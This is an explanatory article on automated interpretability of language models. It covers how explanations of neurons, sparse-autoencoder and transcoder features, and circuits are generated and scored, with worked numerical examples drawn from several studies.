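# Choosing the Units That Automated Interpretability Explains

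## How automated interpretability works

Automated interpretability uses language models to explain in ordinary words what the parts of a neural network do. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers at first did this work by hand, looking at one neuron at a time and writing down what seemed to activate it. By the mid-2010s, they had found neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons this way, so researchers began to hand the job to language models.

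Any automated interpretability study needs three parts. The unit (some researchers say "representational primitive") is the piece of the network being explained, such as a single neuron. The explainer is the language model or agent that writes the explanation. The scorer is the model or test that grades the explanation, usually by how well someone could predict from it alone when the unit is active.

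### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers each layer computes for a given input are that layer's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this recursively as a(l) = f_l(a(l−1)), where a(0) is the input, f_l is the function that layer l computes and a(l) is the layer's activations. Each f_l stays fixed after training, so the activations change only when the input does.

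Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. A layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. Most layers do this in two stages. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block processes each token's stream separately.

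A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP block's hidden layer. Its activation is h = σ(w·x + b), where x is the residual stream, w is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that passes large positive values through and pushes negative ones towards zero. The neuron then adds h·v to the residual stream, where v is its fixed output vector. To explain a neuron fully, we need to know both which inputs make h large and how adding v changes the model's output. Most automated explanations cover only the inputs.

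### From passages to an explanation

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline that follows the usual steps. It explains dictionary features, which are the entries of a large dictionary that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns from a model's activations. The same steps work for neurons.

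The pipeline starts by running a large body of text through the model and recording where each unit is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text in batches of 256. The choice of text matters because the explainer has no examples to work from if a unit never activates. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9b, an open model from Google, on average 15 percent of the features in a layer never activated on this sample, and 30 percent activated no more than 200 times. When the team switched to text closer to the dictionary's training data, the share that never activated fell to 1 percent.

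Next, the pipeline selects passages that activated the unit and shows them to the explainer. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, an open model from Meta, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens emphasised and their strengths listed after the passage. Earlier studies listed every token on its own line with its activation beside it. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, illustrates the newer format with a unit whose highlighted tokens include "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A person would probably guess from these examples that the unit responds to English idioms, and the explainer has to make the same kind of guess.

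The explanation depends strongly on which passages the explainer sees. If it sees only the passages with the highest activations, its explanation tends to be short and specific, and often misses the weaker activations. If the passages are drawn evenly from every tenth of the activation range, the explanation can become too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues report both failures. They found that a random draw from a broader set of passages covered more of a feature's behaviour, but sometimes covered its strongest examples less well. They also acknowledge that 32-token passages are too short for units that stay active over long stretches of text. They estimate that explaining a million features this way costs about $200.

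The last step is to test the explanation on passages the explainer has not seen. The scorer receives the explanation and these passages, but not the activations, and predicts something about the unit. Studies differ mainly in what the scorer predicts.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts how active the unit is at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relation, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when the predictions tend to fall as the real activations rise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how pipeline choices affect scores, uses predictions on a scale of 1 to 10. For example, if a unit's real activations on a five-token passage are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, a scorer that predicts 1, 1, 10, 1 and 1 identifies the most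 active token but misses the weaker one, and the correlation is 0.97. If the scorer had placed the 10 on the first token instead, the correlation would have been −0.32.

Simulation is expensive because the scorer must predict the unit's activation on every token, so studies commonly test on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the unit most strongly. Paulo and colleagues also doubt that explanations should predict activation strength. A typical dictionary feature is active in less than 0.01 percent of contexts, so most of the variation in its activations lies in whether it is active at all. They argue that a good explanation should work as a binary classifier that separates passages that activate the unit from those that don't.

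Detection scoring tests an explanation by having a scorer use it to judge whether whole passages activate the unit. Suppose the test contains 10 activating and 10 non-activating passages, and the scorer accepts 9 of the activating passages and 2 of the others. It is right on 90 percent of the activating passages and 80 percent of the non-activating ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A scorer that accepted every passage would get (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same score expected from random guessing.

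Some studies report detection as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones. It equals the chance that the scorer rates a random activating passage above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. When the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, and both are 0.85 in the example above. The two can differ when the scorer gives graded answers, such as a probability for each passage. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses the AUC, so its detection scores are not always comparable with balanced accuracies from other studies.

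A scorer can do well at detection without identifying which word in the passage activates the unit. Fuzzing tests for this by highlighting certain tokens in each passage and having the scorer judge whether they are the ones that activate the unit. For the idiom unit, correct highlighting would mark "over the moon" and incorrect highlighting might mark "he was". Fuzzing measures something similar to simulation, and Paulo and colleagues found that it correlates with simulation more strongly than their other scores do. Fuzzing and detection also complement each other, because an explanation that names the right token but omits the context in which it matters can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, particularly if the token is common.

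All three scores concern the inputs that activate a unit, which suits some units poorly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9b that, when active, caused the model to write words associated with reputation. The inputs that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring. They change the unit's activation while the model writes, show the resulting text to the scorer, and measure how much higher the explanation's probability is under the scorer after that text than after the model's ordinary text. A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe, so they compare only interventions of equal strength.

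Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only how well a description predicts a feature's activations. Joshi and colleagues point out that accurate predictions on held-out text do not confirm the feature's causal role.

### The 2023 study of GPT-2 XL

Simulation scoring comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), which set the pattern for the field. The researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. GPT-4 was both explainer and scorer. It read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only that explanation, it simulated the neuron's activations on text. One explanation, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of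 AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* acknowledges that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored badly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 means that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for 64 percent of the variance in the real activations, so these explanations captured most of what the neurons did on the test passages. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to find good explanations for many interesting ones.

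Later accounts usually quote a different number. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the share of neurons that the project interpreted as 1.7 percent, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* rounds it to about 2 percent. Neither article gives the criterion. But 1.7 percent of 307,200 is about 5,200 neurons, far more than the thousand or so that reached 0.8, so the figure presumably counts neurons above some lower cut-off on the simulation score. If so, it is the share of neurons for which one explainer's short description passed one test at one threshold, not the share that a patient human could understand. The difference matters because the figure now serves as a baseline for much higher percentages from 2026. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi rejects that comparison as not like for like.

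The researchers found several ways to raise the low scores. Scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. More capable explaining models also scored higher on average, though human explanations were still better than GPT-4's. Training the model being explained with different activation functions (the σ in the formula above) made its neurons easier to explain. The method worked less well on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

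OpenAI listed further reasons for caution. A short phrase could not explain a neuron that represented many distinct concepts, or a single concept for which people have no word. The explanations also described only the text that activates a neuron, not its downstream effects. A neuron that activates on full stops, for example, might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. And since the explanations described correlations, even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an outside audit, soon confirmed some of these concerns. It tested whether a neuron activates on all and only the text that its explanation picks out, and whether intervening on the neuron has the effect that the explanation implies. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had the most confidence showed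 high error rates and little causal effect.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Most researchers attributed these results to the neurons themselves. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, although the most natural unit of computation in a network, is not a natural unit for human understanding.

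The leading explanation for why training would produce such neurons was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. In such a case, each concept could have its own pattern of activation across the two neurons, with the five patterns spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart.

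| Concept in the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| violins | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| taxes | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Norway | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Multiplying the observed activations by each concept's pattern, neuron by neuron, and adding up the products shows which concept is present. Text about violins produces the activations (0.31, 0.95). The sum for violins is 0.31 × 0.31 + 0.95 × 0.95, or about 1. The sum is 0.31 for both dogs and taxes, and −0.81 for each of the other two concepts. The sum for the right concept is clearly the largest, so later layers could recover all five concepts from only two neurons.

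Superposition causes interference when concepts occur together. If a passage mentions both dogs and taxes, their patterns add up to (0.19, 0.59). The sum for violins is then 0.62, while the sums for dogs and taxes are only 0.19 each, so the reading is "violins", which the passage never mentioned. Interference does little harm as long as the concepts seldom occur together. If each of the five turned up independently in 1 percent of passages, only about one in fifty of the passages that contain any of them would contain two or more. Superposition is therefore most plausible where concepts are numerous and individually rare, as they are in ordinary text.

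Neuron B activates on passages about violins and, less strongly, on passages about taxes, so an explainer has to describe two subjects connected only by their positions on the circle. In a real network, a neuron could be part of the patterns for a great many concepts, and no short phrase would cover them. The hypothesis also implies that the grouping is close to accidental. Cammarata, who disputes the whole account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), writes that if the account were right, the network could have folded its concepts together in many almost equally good ways, so we would learn almost nothing from which ones share a neuron.

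The direction for violins is a much better unit. Its sum is about 1 when violins appear and at most 0.31 when any other single concept does, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases. Researchers who accepted superposition concluded that they should look for such directions, but nobody knows in advance where they lie. The researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of candidate directions from the activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes two other observations that encouraged this shift. Representations appeared to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, appeared to involve many neurons at once.

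However, a low score does not by itself show that superposition is to blame, because the fault may lie with the explainer or the scorer instead. Suppose that the explainer describes neuron B as responding to violins, and that a detection test uses five violin passages, five tax passages and ten passages that do not activate the neuron. The scorer accepts only the violin passages, for a balanced accuracy of (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. A neuron that mixes violins with taxes has no simple description, but a more careful explainer would have noticed the tax passages and written "violins or taxes", which would have scored 1. The score also depends on the test. If the test had drawn only on the neuron's strongest activations, all ten activating passages would have been about violins, and the incomplete explanation would have scored 1.

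## The case for learned sparse dictionaries

The better explanation of neuron B, "violins or taxes", is correct, but an activation of 0.59 could still come from a passage about taxes or from a weaker mention of violins. Researchers who favour learned dictionaries would therefore say that the overlapping directions have to be separated before explaining anything, and that using a more capable explainer would not remove that need.

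*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) sets out this position and tests it on a one-layer language model. One of the model's neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. The team wanted to replace such neurons with features that meet three requirements: people can describe what activates each feature, they can describe its effects on later computation in a way that fits that description, and the features account for a large part of what the layer does. The usual scores test only the first requirement.

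The team had also tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. They limited how many neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case to one, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Training can favour a polysemantic neuron even then, because it can give a lower loss. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and has to predict the next token in four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model is certain in that context and guesses among three tokens in the others, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

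The example also shows that a dictionary can help only where the concepts have different directions. The neuron's activation is the same for A and B, so no method that reads only this activation could separate them.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer and learns its dictionary by reproducing another model's activations. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Let x be the list of activations at one place in the model for one token. The encoder turns x into a longer list f, and the decoder uses f to rebuild x:

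f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of W_d is the feature's direction, which has length 1. The decoder therefore writes x as a weighted sum of directions plus a constant, b_d. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise the average over many tokens of

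L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of f (the sum of the feature activations) multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much sparsity matters. Without this penalty, the problem would have no single answer, because a dictionary with more directions than x has entries can usually reconstruct x in many ways.

Suppose x has two entries and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation x = (1.2, 1.6) is twice the third direction, so the autoencoder can code it with the third feature alone, at 2. It can also code it with the first two features, at 1.2 and 1.6. Both codes rebuild x perfectly, but the L1 norm is 2 for the single feature and 2.8 for the pair. With λ at 0.4, the losses are 0.8 and 1.12, so training favours the single feature.

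That is the right result if the network has one concept in the third direction. But the penalty has the same effect if it has two concepts, one on each axis, that often occur together. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. They acknowledge that the L1 penalty may have pushed training too far towards such combinations, but suspect that some are real, because a network with a separate direction for "the" in physics can predict the next word more sharply than one that adds together its predictions for "the" and for physics.

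If the encoder only measured how far x points in each direction, it would get 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 in the example. All three features would then be active, and the decoder would return (2.4, 3.2), twice the correct answer. The encoder can prevent this by learning weights that differ from the directions. Weights of (1, −0.75) for the first feature, for instance, give 1 on the activation (1, 0) and 0 on (1.2, 1.6). Bricken and colleagues saw this in their trained autoencoders, where features with similar directions had encoder weights that tilted away from each other.

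The L1 penalty has a side effect, which is that it makes every active feature read too low. With only the third feature in use, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, the feature settles at 1.8 although the true value is 2. Two newer activation functions enforce sparsity without penalising the size of the activations:

- TopK keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 it would keep the 2.0 in the example and drop the 1.2 and 1.6, which gives a perfect reconstruction. However, it allows the same number of features for a simple token as for a complicated one.
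- JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold. An encoder output above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. Thresholds of 1.8 would again leave only the third feature active. The number of active features can vary from token to token, and a penalty on that number during training keeps it small.

Paulo and colleagues explained dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9b. In most layers, an average of 30 to 60 features were active on each token.

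The strength of the penalty can change which units a researcher explains. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. One neuron there responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised λ, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger, which suggests that the double-curve feature was partly an artefact of too weak a penalty. The dictionary also contained detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. Gorton chose these examples and does not claim to have shown systematically that they are typical.

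### Transcoders and replacement models

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are present at a layer, but not how the layer computed them. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out, a dictionary feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. To trace the feature back through an MLP block, a researcher would have to follow all of them. Dunefsky and colleagues instead train a transcoder, which is a wider and sparser substitute for the block itself. It takes the block's input x and predicts the block's output y:

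f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

ŷ = W_d f + b_d

The loss is the same as before, except that the error is now ‖y − ŷ‖². This change makes the connections between features much easier to compute. When a feature in one layer is active, it adds its activation times its direction to the residual stream. A feature in a later layer multiplies the stream by its encoder weights. If we ignore the rescaling between layers, the first feature's direct effect on the second is its activation times the dot product of its direction with the second feature's encoder weights. If the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the first feature adds 0.6 to the second one's input. The dot product is the same for every prompt, so only the activation has to be computed from the text. Attribution graphs chart effects of this kind. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories have replicated and extended these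 graphs.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a term W_skip x to the output. This term computes the linear part of the block's function, so the features have less to reproduce. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary ones, and their features were just as interpretable. But the skip term contains no features, so explaining the features leaves out what that term computes.

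In a replacement model, transcoders take the place of the MLP blocks. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how, in such a model processing a sentence about Michael Jordan, a feature for Jordan in one layer and a feature for sport in another could combine into a feature for discussions of basketball. This would explain the replacement model, but it would apply to the original only to the extent that the two models compute the same thing. Researchers have two common ways to check whether they do.

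The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how well a transcoder reproduces a block's output:

FVU = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

The sums run over tokens, and ȳ is the block's average output. An FVU of 0 means the transcoder reproduces the block's output exactly, and a transcoder that always returned the average would get 1. If the outputs' average squared distance from their mean is 10 and the transcoder's average squared error is 2, the FVU is 0.2.

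The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original model's predictions with the replacement's. If p is the original's probability for a possible next token and q is the replacement's, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. Suppose the original gives "rain" a probability of 0.9 and "snow" 0.1. A replacement that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.04, and one that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has 0.23.

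The two measures can disagree. FVU counts every error by its size, whether or not later layers use that part of the output. A transcoder could reproduce almost all the variance and still miss the one small component that decides between "rain" and "snow", in which case FVU would be low and KL high. Errors can also build up when transcoders replace several blocks, because each one receives an input that the earlier ones have distorted. KL would reflect this, but an FVU measured separately for each block would not. Even a KL of zero would show only that the two models make the same predictions on the text tested, since different computations can produce the same predictions.

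Bricken and colleagues used a related check for their sparse autoencoder. They substituted its output for the real activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The substitution did 21 percent as much damage as deleting the MLP block, so by their measure the 4,096 features recovered 79 percent of the block's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent. They regard such percentages as overestimates because a model with a deleted block is an especially bad baseline, and they found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP block could reach similar figures. Neurons have an advantage on this check because a complete set of them rebuilds the activations exactly.

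A stricter test would replace the activations with those a language model predicts from the explanations alone, which would test the units and their explanations together. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that doing this for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

### The same explainer with different units

If the units cause the low scores, scores should rise when researchers change the units and keep the explainer and scorer the same. Bricken and colleagues compared the 512 neurons of their one-layer model with the 4,096 features of their main dictionary in this way. They left out 168 features that were never active and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples. Almost none of the very rare features were interpretable, so leaving them out helped the dictionary, but they were too few to change the result for the typical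 feature.

One of the features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which it is most active. When the team set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron matched the feature. The one with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part, so anyone who looked only at neurons would have missed the feature.

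To find out whether such features were typical, one of the researchers rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. The team then had Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, write explanations from 49 examples per unit and use those explanations to predict activations on 60 short passages. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

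Claude 2 also used the same explanations to predict which next tokens each unit makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This 16-point margin is probably the strongest part of the automated evidence, because the autoencoder's training used no information about its features' effects. A match between what activates a feature and how it affects the output is therefore unlikely to come from the training method alone.

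A control experiment by the same team shows that the margin in predicting activations is weaker evidence. They shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and trained a new dictionary on its activations. The median feature from the shuffled model got a higher automated score than the median feature from the real one. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them very easy to explain. Among features that responded to more than one token, the real model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as poorly as neurons. Explanations of the shuffled model's features were also no better than chance at predicting effects on the output. A unit can therefore get a high activation score because it reflects something simple in the text, even if the network doesn't use it.

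The margin also depends on the choice of test passages. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the passages by how often each level of activation occurs in ordinary text, many features' scores fell almost to zero, while neurons' scores fell less. On random text, 88 percent of the features' activations were zero, compared with 54 percent of the neurons'. When a unit is so rarely active, even a few false positives can outweigh everything the explanation gets right.

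Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on much larger models. They used the pipeline described earlier, with Llama 3.1 70b Instruct as both explainer and scorer, and tested each explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Because many neurons are active on each token, they counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 most active in its layer. The table gives median scores.

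| Unit | Model | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (top 32) | Gemma 2 9b | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Dictionary of 16,000 features | Gemma 2 9b | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Dictionary of 131,000 features | Gemma 2 9b | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neurons (top 32) | Llama 3.1 8b | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Dictionary of 262,000 features, MLP output | Llama 3.1 8b | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Dictionary of 262,000 features, residual stream | Llama 3.1 8b | 0.81 | 0.83 |

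Randomly assigned explanations scored 0.51 on both tests, barely below the explanations of Llama's neurons. A dictionary with random weights scored about 0.55, which shows that sparsity alone is not enough and the directions have to be learned. The control in the 2023 study instead used a learned dictionary and a scrambled model.

On Gemma, the larger dictionary scored 0.15 higher than the neurons in detection. Within this pipeline, changing the explainer made much less difference than changing the unit. With the same dictionary, median detection was 0.70 for explanations written by Llama 3.1 8b and 0.74 for those written by either the 70b model or people.

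But the explainer's instructions favored dictionary features over neurons. It was told to keep its explanations short and not to list several possible interpretations. This suits a feature that responds to one thing, but discourages an answer such as "violins or taxes", which a polysemantic neuron needs. Bricken and colleagues also asked Claude 2 to be succinct. These margins therefore show that dictionary features are easier to describe in one short phrase, but not how well an explainer would describe neurons if it could write more or list the cases separately.

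Detection may also be an easier test for dictionary features than for neurons. About as many features as neurons were active on each token, but the dictionaries are far larger than the layers, so the average feature is active less often than the average neuron. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random non-activating passages are a poor test of rare features. For example, "physics" is an incomplete explanation of a feature that responds to "the" only in physics texts, but it could still score well because random passages are seldom about physics. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific, which could explain some of the larger Gemma dictionary's lead over the smaller one.

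In a later study, Paulo and colleagues compared two kinds of dictionary, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, trained on the same data for each of four language models. They used the same explainer to score samples of about 500 features, or about 50 for the more expensive simulation test. The transcoder features were significantly more interpretable. Since neither dictionary consists of neurons, a bias towards units with short descriptions is less of a concern here. The difference may partly come from where each dictionary reads from the model. A transcoder's encoder reads the input to the MLP block, which comes from the residual stream, and in the Llama results above the residual-stream dictionary scored slightly higher than the one for MLP outputs. The result for Gemma is the least reliable, because the sparse autoencoders there reconstructed their activations far worse than the transcoders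 did, and a poorly fitted autoencoder could have less interpretable features whatever its training target.

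## The case for explaining circuits

Even a dictionary with a perfect label for every feature would only list what a model represents, without explaining how the model uses it. Sawant and Krejčí raise this problem for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a layer's activations to test whether some information is present there. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not how the model uses it.

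Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", while features labelled "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital cities" are active. The model might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. But it could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, in which case the Texas feature would be active without affecting the answer. The labels would be the same either way, but editing what the model stores about the capital of Texas would change this answer only in the first case.

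Researchers who want to explain computations use the circuit as their unit. A circuit is a set of nodes and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. An explanation of a circuit has to cover what each node receives from earlier nodes and what it passes on. Sawant and Krejčí write that the approach relies on the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If the hypothesis were false, each circuit explanation would apply to only one network.

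### Finding circuits by intervention

When researchers first drew circuits in language models, they used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, a query-key (QK) circuit determines which earlier tokens the head reads, and an output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from them into the current token's residual stream.

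The standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which Wang and colleagues described in 2022. It lets GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) lists 18 of the circuit's attention heads in six groups. Three heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Two heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, which allows four more to detect the repetition by another route. Four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pass the result to the end of the prompt, where they keep three name-mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. The last two heads lower the probability of the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge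 against overconfident mistakes.

A circuit for the same task in Pythia-160M, a model from another developer, has five of these six groups, which is some evidence for universality.

The main tool for finding such roles is activation patching. Researchers run the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual one, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, where the right answer is "John". They then repeat the original run but replace one head's output with its output from the counterfactual run. If this lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.7 to 0.4, the head must carry information that differs between the prompts and that the model uses for its answer. If the probability stays the same, the head may play no part, or it may carry the same information in both runs. The choice of counterfactual therefore limits what the test can find.

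GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, with more than 11,000 pairs in which one could feed into the other, so researchers have automated the search for circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. ACDC tests connections by intervention and prunes those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by estimating the effects. It multiplies the change in a connection's value between the two prompts by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with that value. If the value falls by 1.5 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is −0.3. The estimate can be wrong where the output does not change in proportion to the value, so the EAP-IG variant averages the gradient over several points between the two values.

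Automated pruning can still return the wrong circuit if nodes depend on each other. When two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing because the other makes up for it, so a search that tests them one at a time could drop both. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes the opposite case. If one component adds 3 to the score of "Mary" and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the answer unchanged, but removing either alone would change it. The paper argues that both components belong in the explanation.

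### One attribution graph, from prompt to output

A whole head or MLP block may do several unrelated things, so researchers began using dictionary features as circuit nodes, which they can test with the same interventions. If the features come from transcoders, they can also draw attribution graphs, which show, for one prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

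Researchers have drawn such graphs for the Dallas question in a Claude Haiku model, with transcoder features as nodes, and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with individual neurons as nodes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two analyses found very similar circuits, in which the model retrieves the state and then its capital. People had to interpret both graphs by hand, a step that Arora and colleagues automated for Llama.

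The pipeline works backwards from the output. It adds up the scores of the five most likely next tokens, then calculates each neuron's attribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that total. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.1 has an attribution of 0.3. The cut-off is 0.5 percent of the total, so if the total is 50, the cut-off is 0.25 and this neuron stays in the graph. A similar calculation between pairs of neurons gives the connections. To keep the arithmetic linear, the pipeline treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant taken from the prompt, and ignores any effect that a neuron has on attention weights.

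The pipeline then groups neurons with similar roles into supernodes. For each neuron, it lists how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate answer. To compare two neurons, it computes an input similarity from the first lists and an output similarity from the second, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.8 get a score of 0, which keeps neurons with opposite effects apart. Finally, language models describe each supernode from the two kinds of lists.

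Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Arora and colleagues tested the supernodes by setting all the neurons in one of them to zero:

- Without the supernode labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4 percent.
- Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent.
- Without a supernode that suppresses the names of southern capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4 percent.

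These results support the two-step account. A model with only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would have no obvious reason to answer "Texas" when the capital supernode is off. But "Austin" was still the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" supernode, so other nodes must carry part of the same information. Removing most of the other supernodes had little effect, so they may matter little or have backups.

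Arora and colleagues also compared the pipeline's descriptions of eight human-chosen supernodes with an expert's. A second language model predicted each supernode's inputs and effects from the descriptions. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.77 for the pipeline and 0.78 for the expert. For effects on the output, the pipeline scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. However, the pipeline had an advantage because it kept the best-scoring of 20 descriptions for each supernode.

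*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes a simpler pipeline, in which a language model groups features using their existing descriptions. On automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as groups made by people. On a two-step task about capitals, the pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. This test is weaker than it may seem, because a language model that has already learned that Dallas is in Texas can look for a "Texas" group without any evidence that the network uses it. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs from completions of Wikipedia text and had a language model select interesting ones for people to review.

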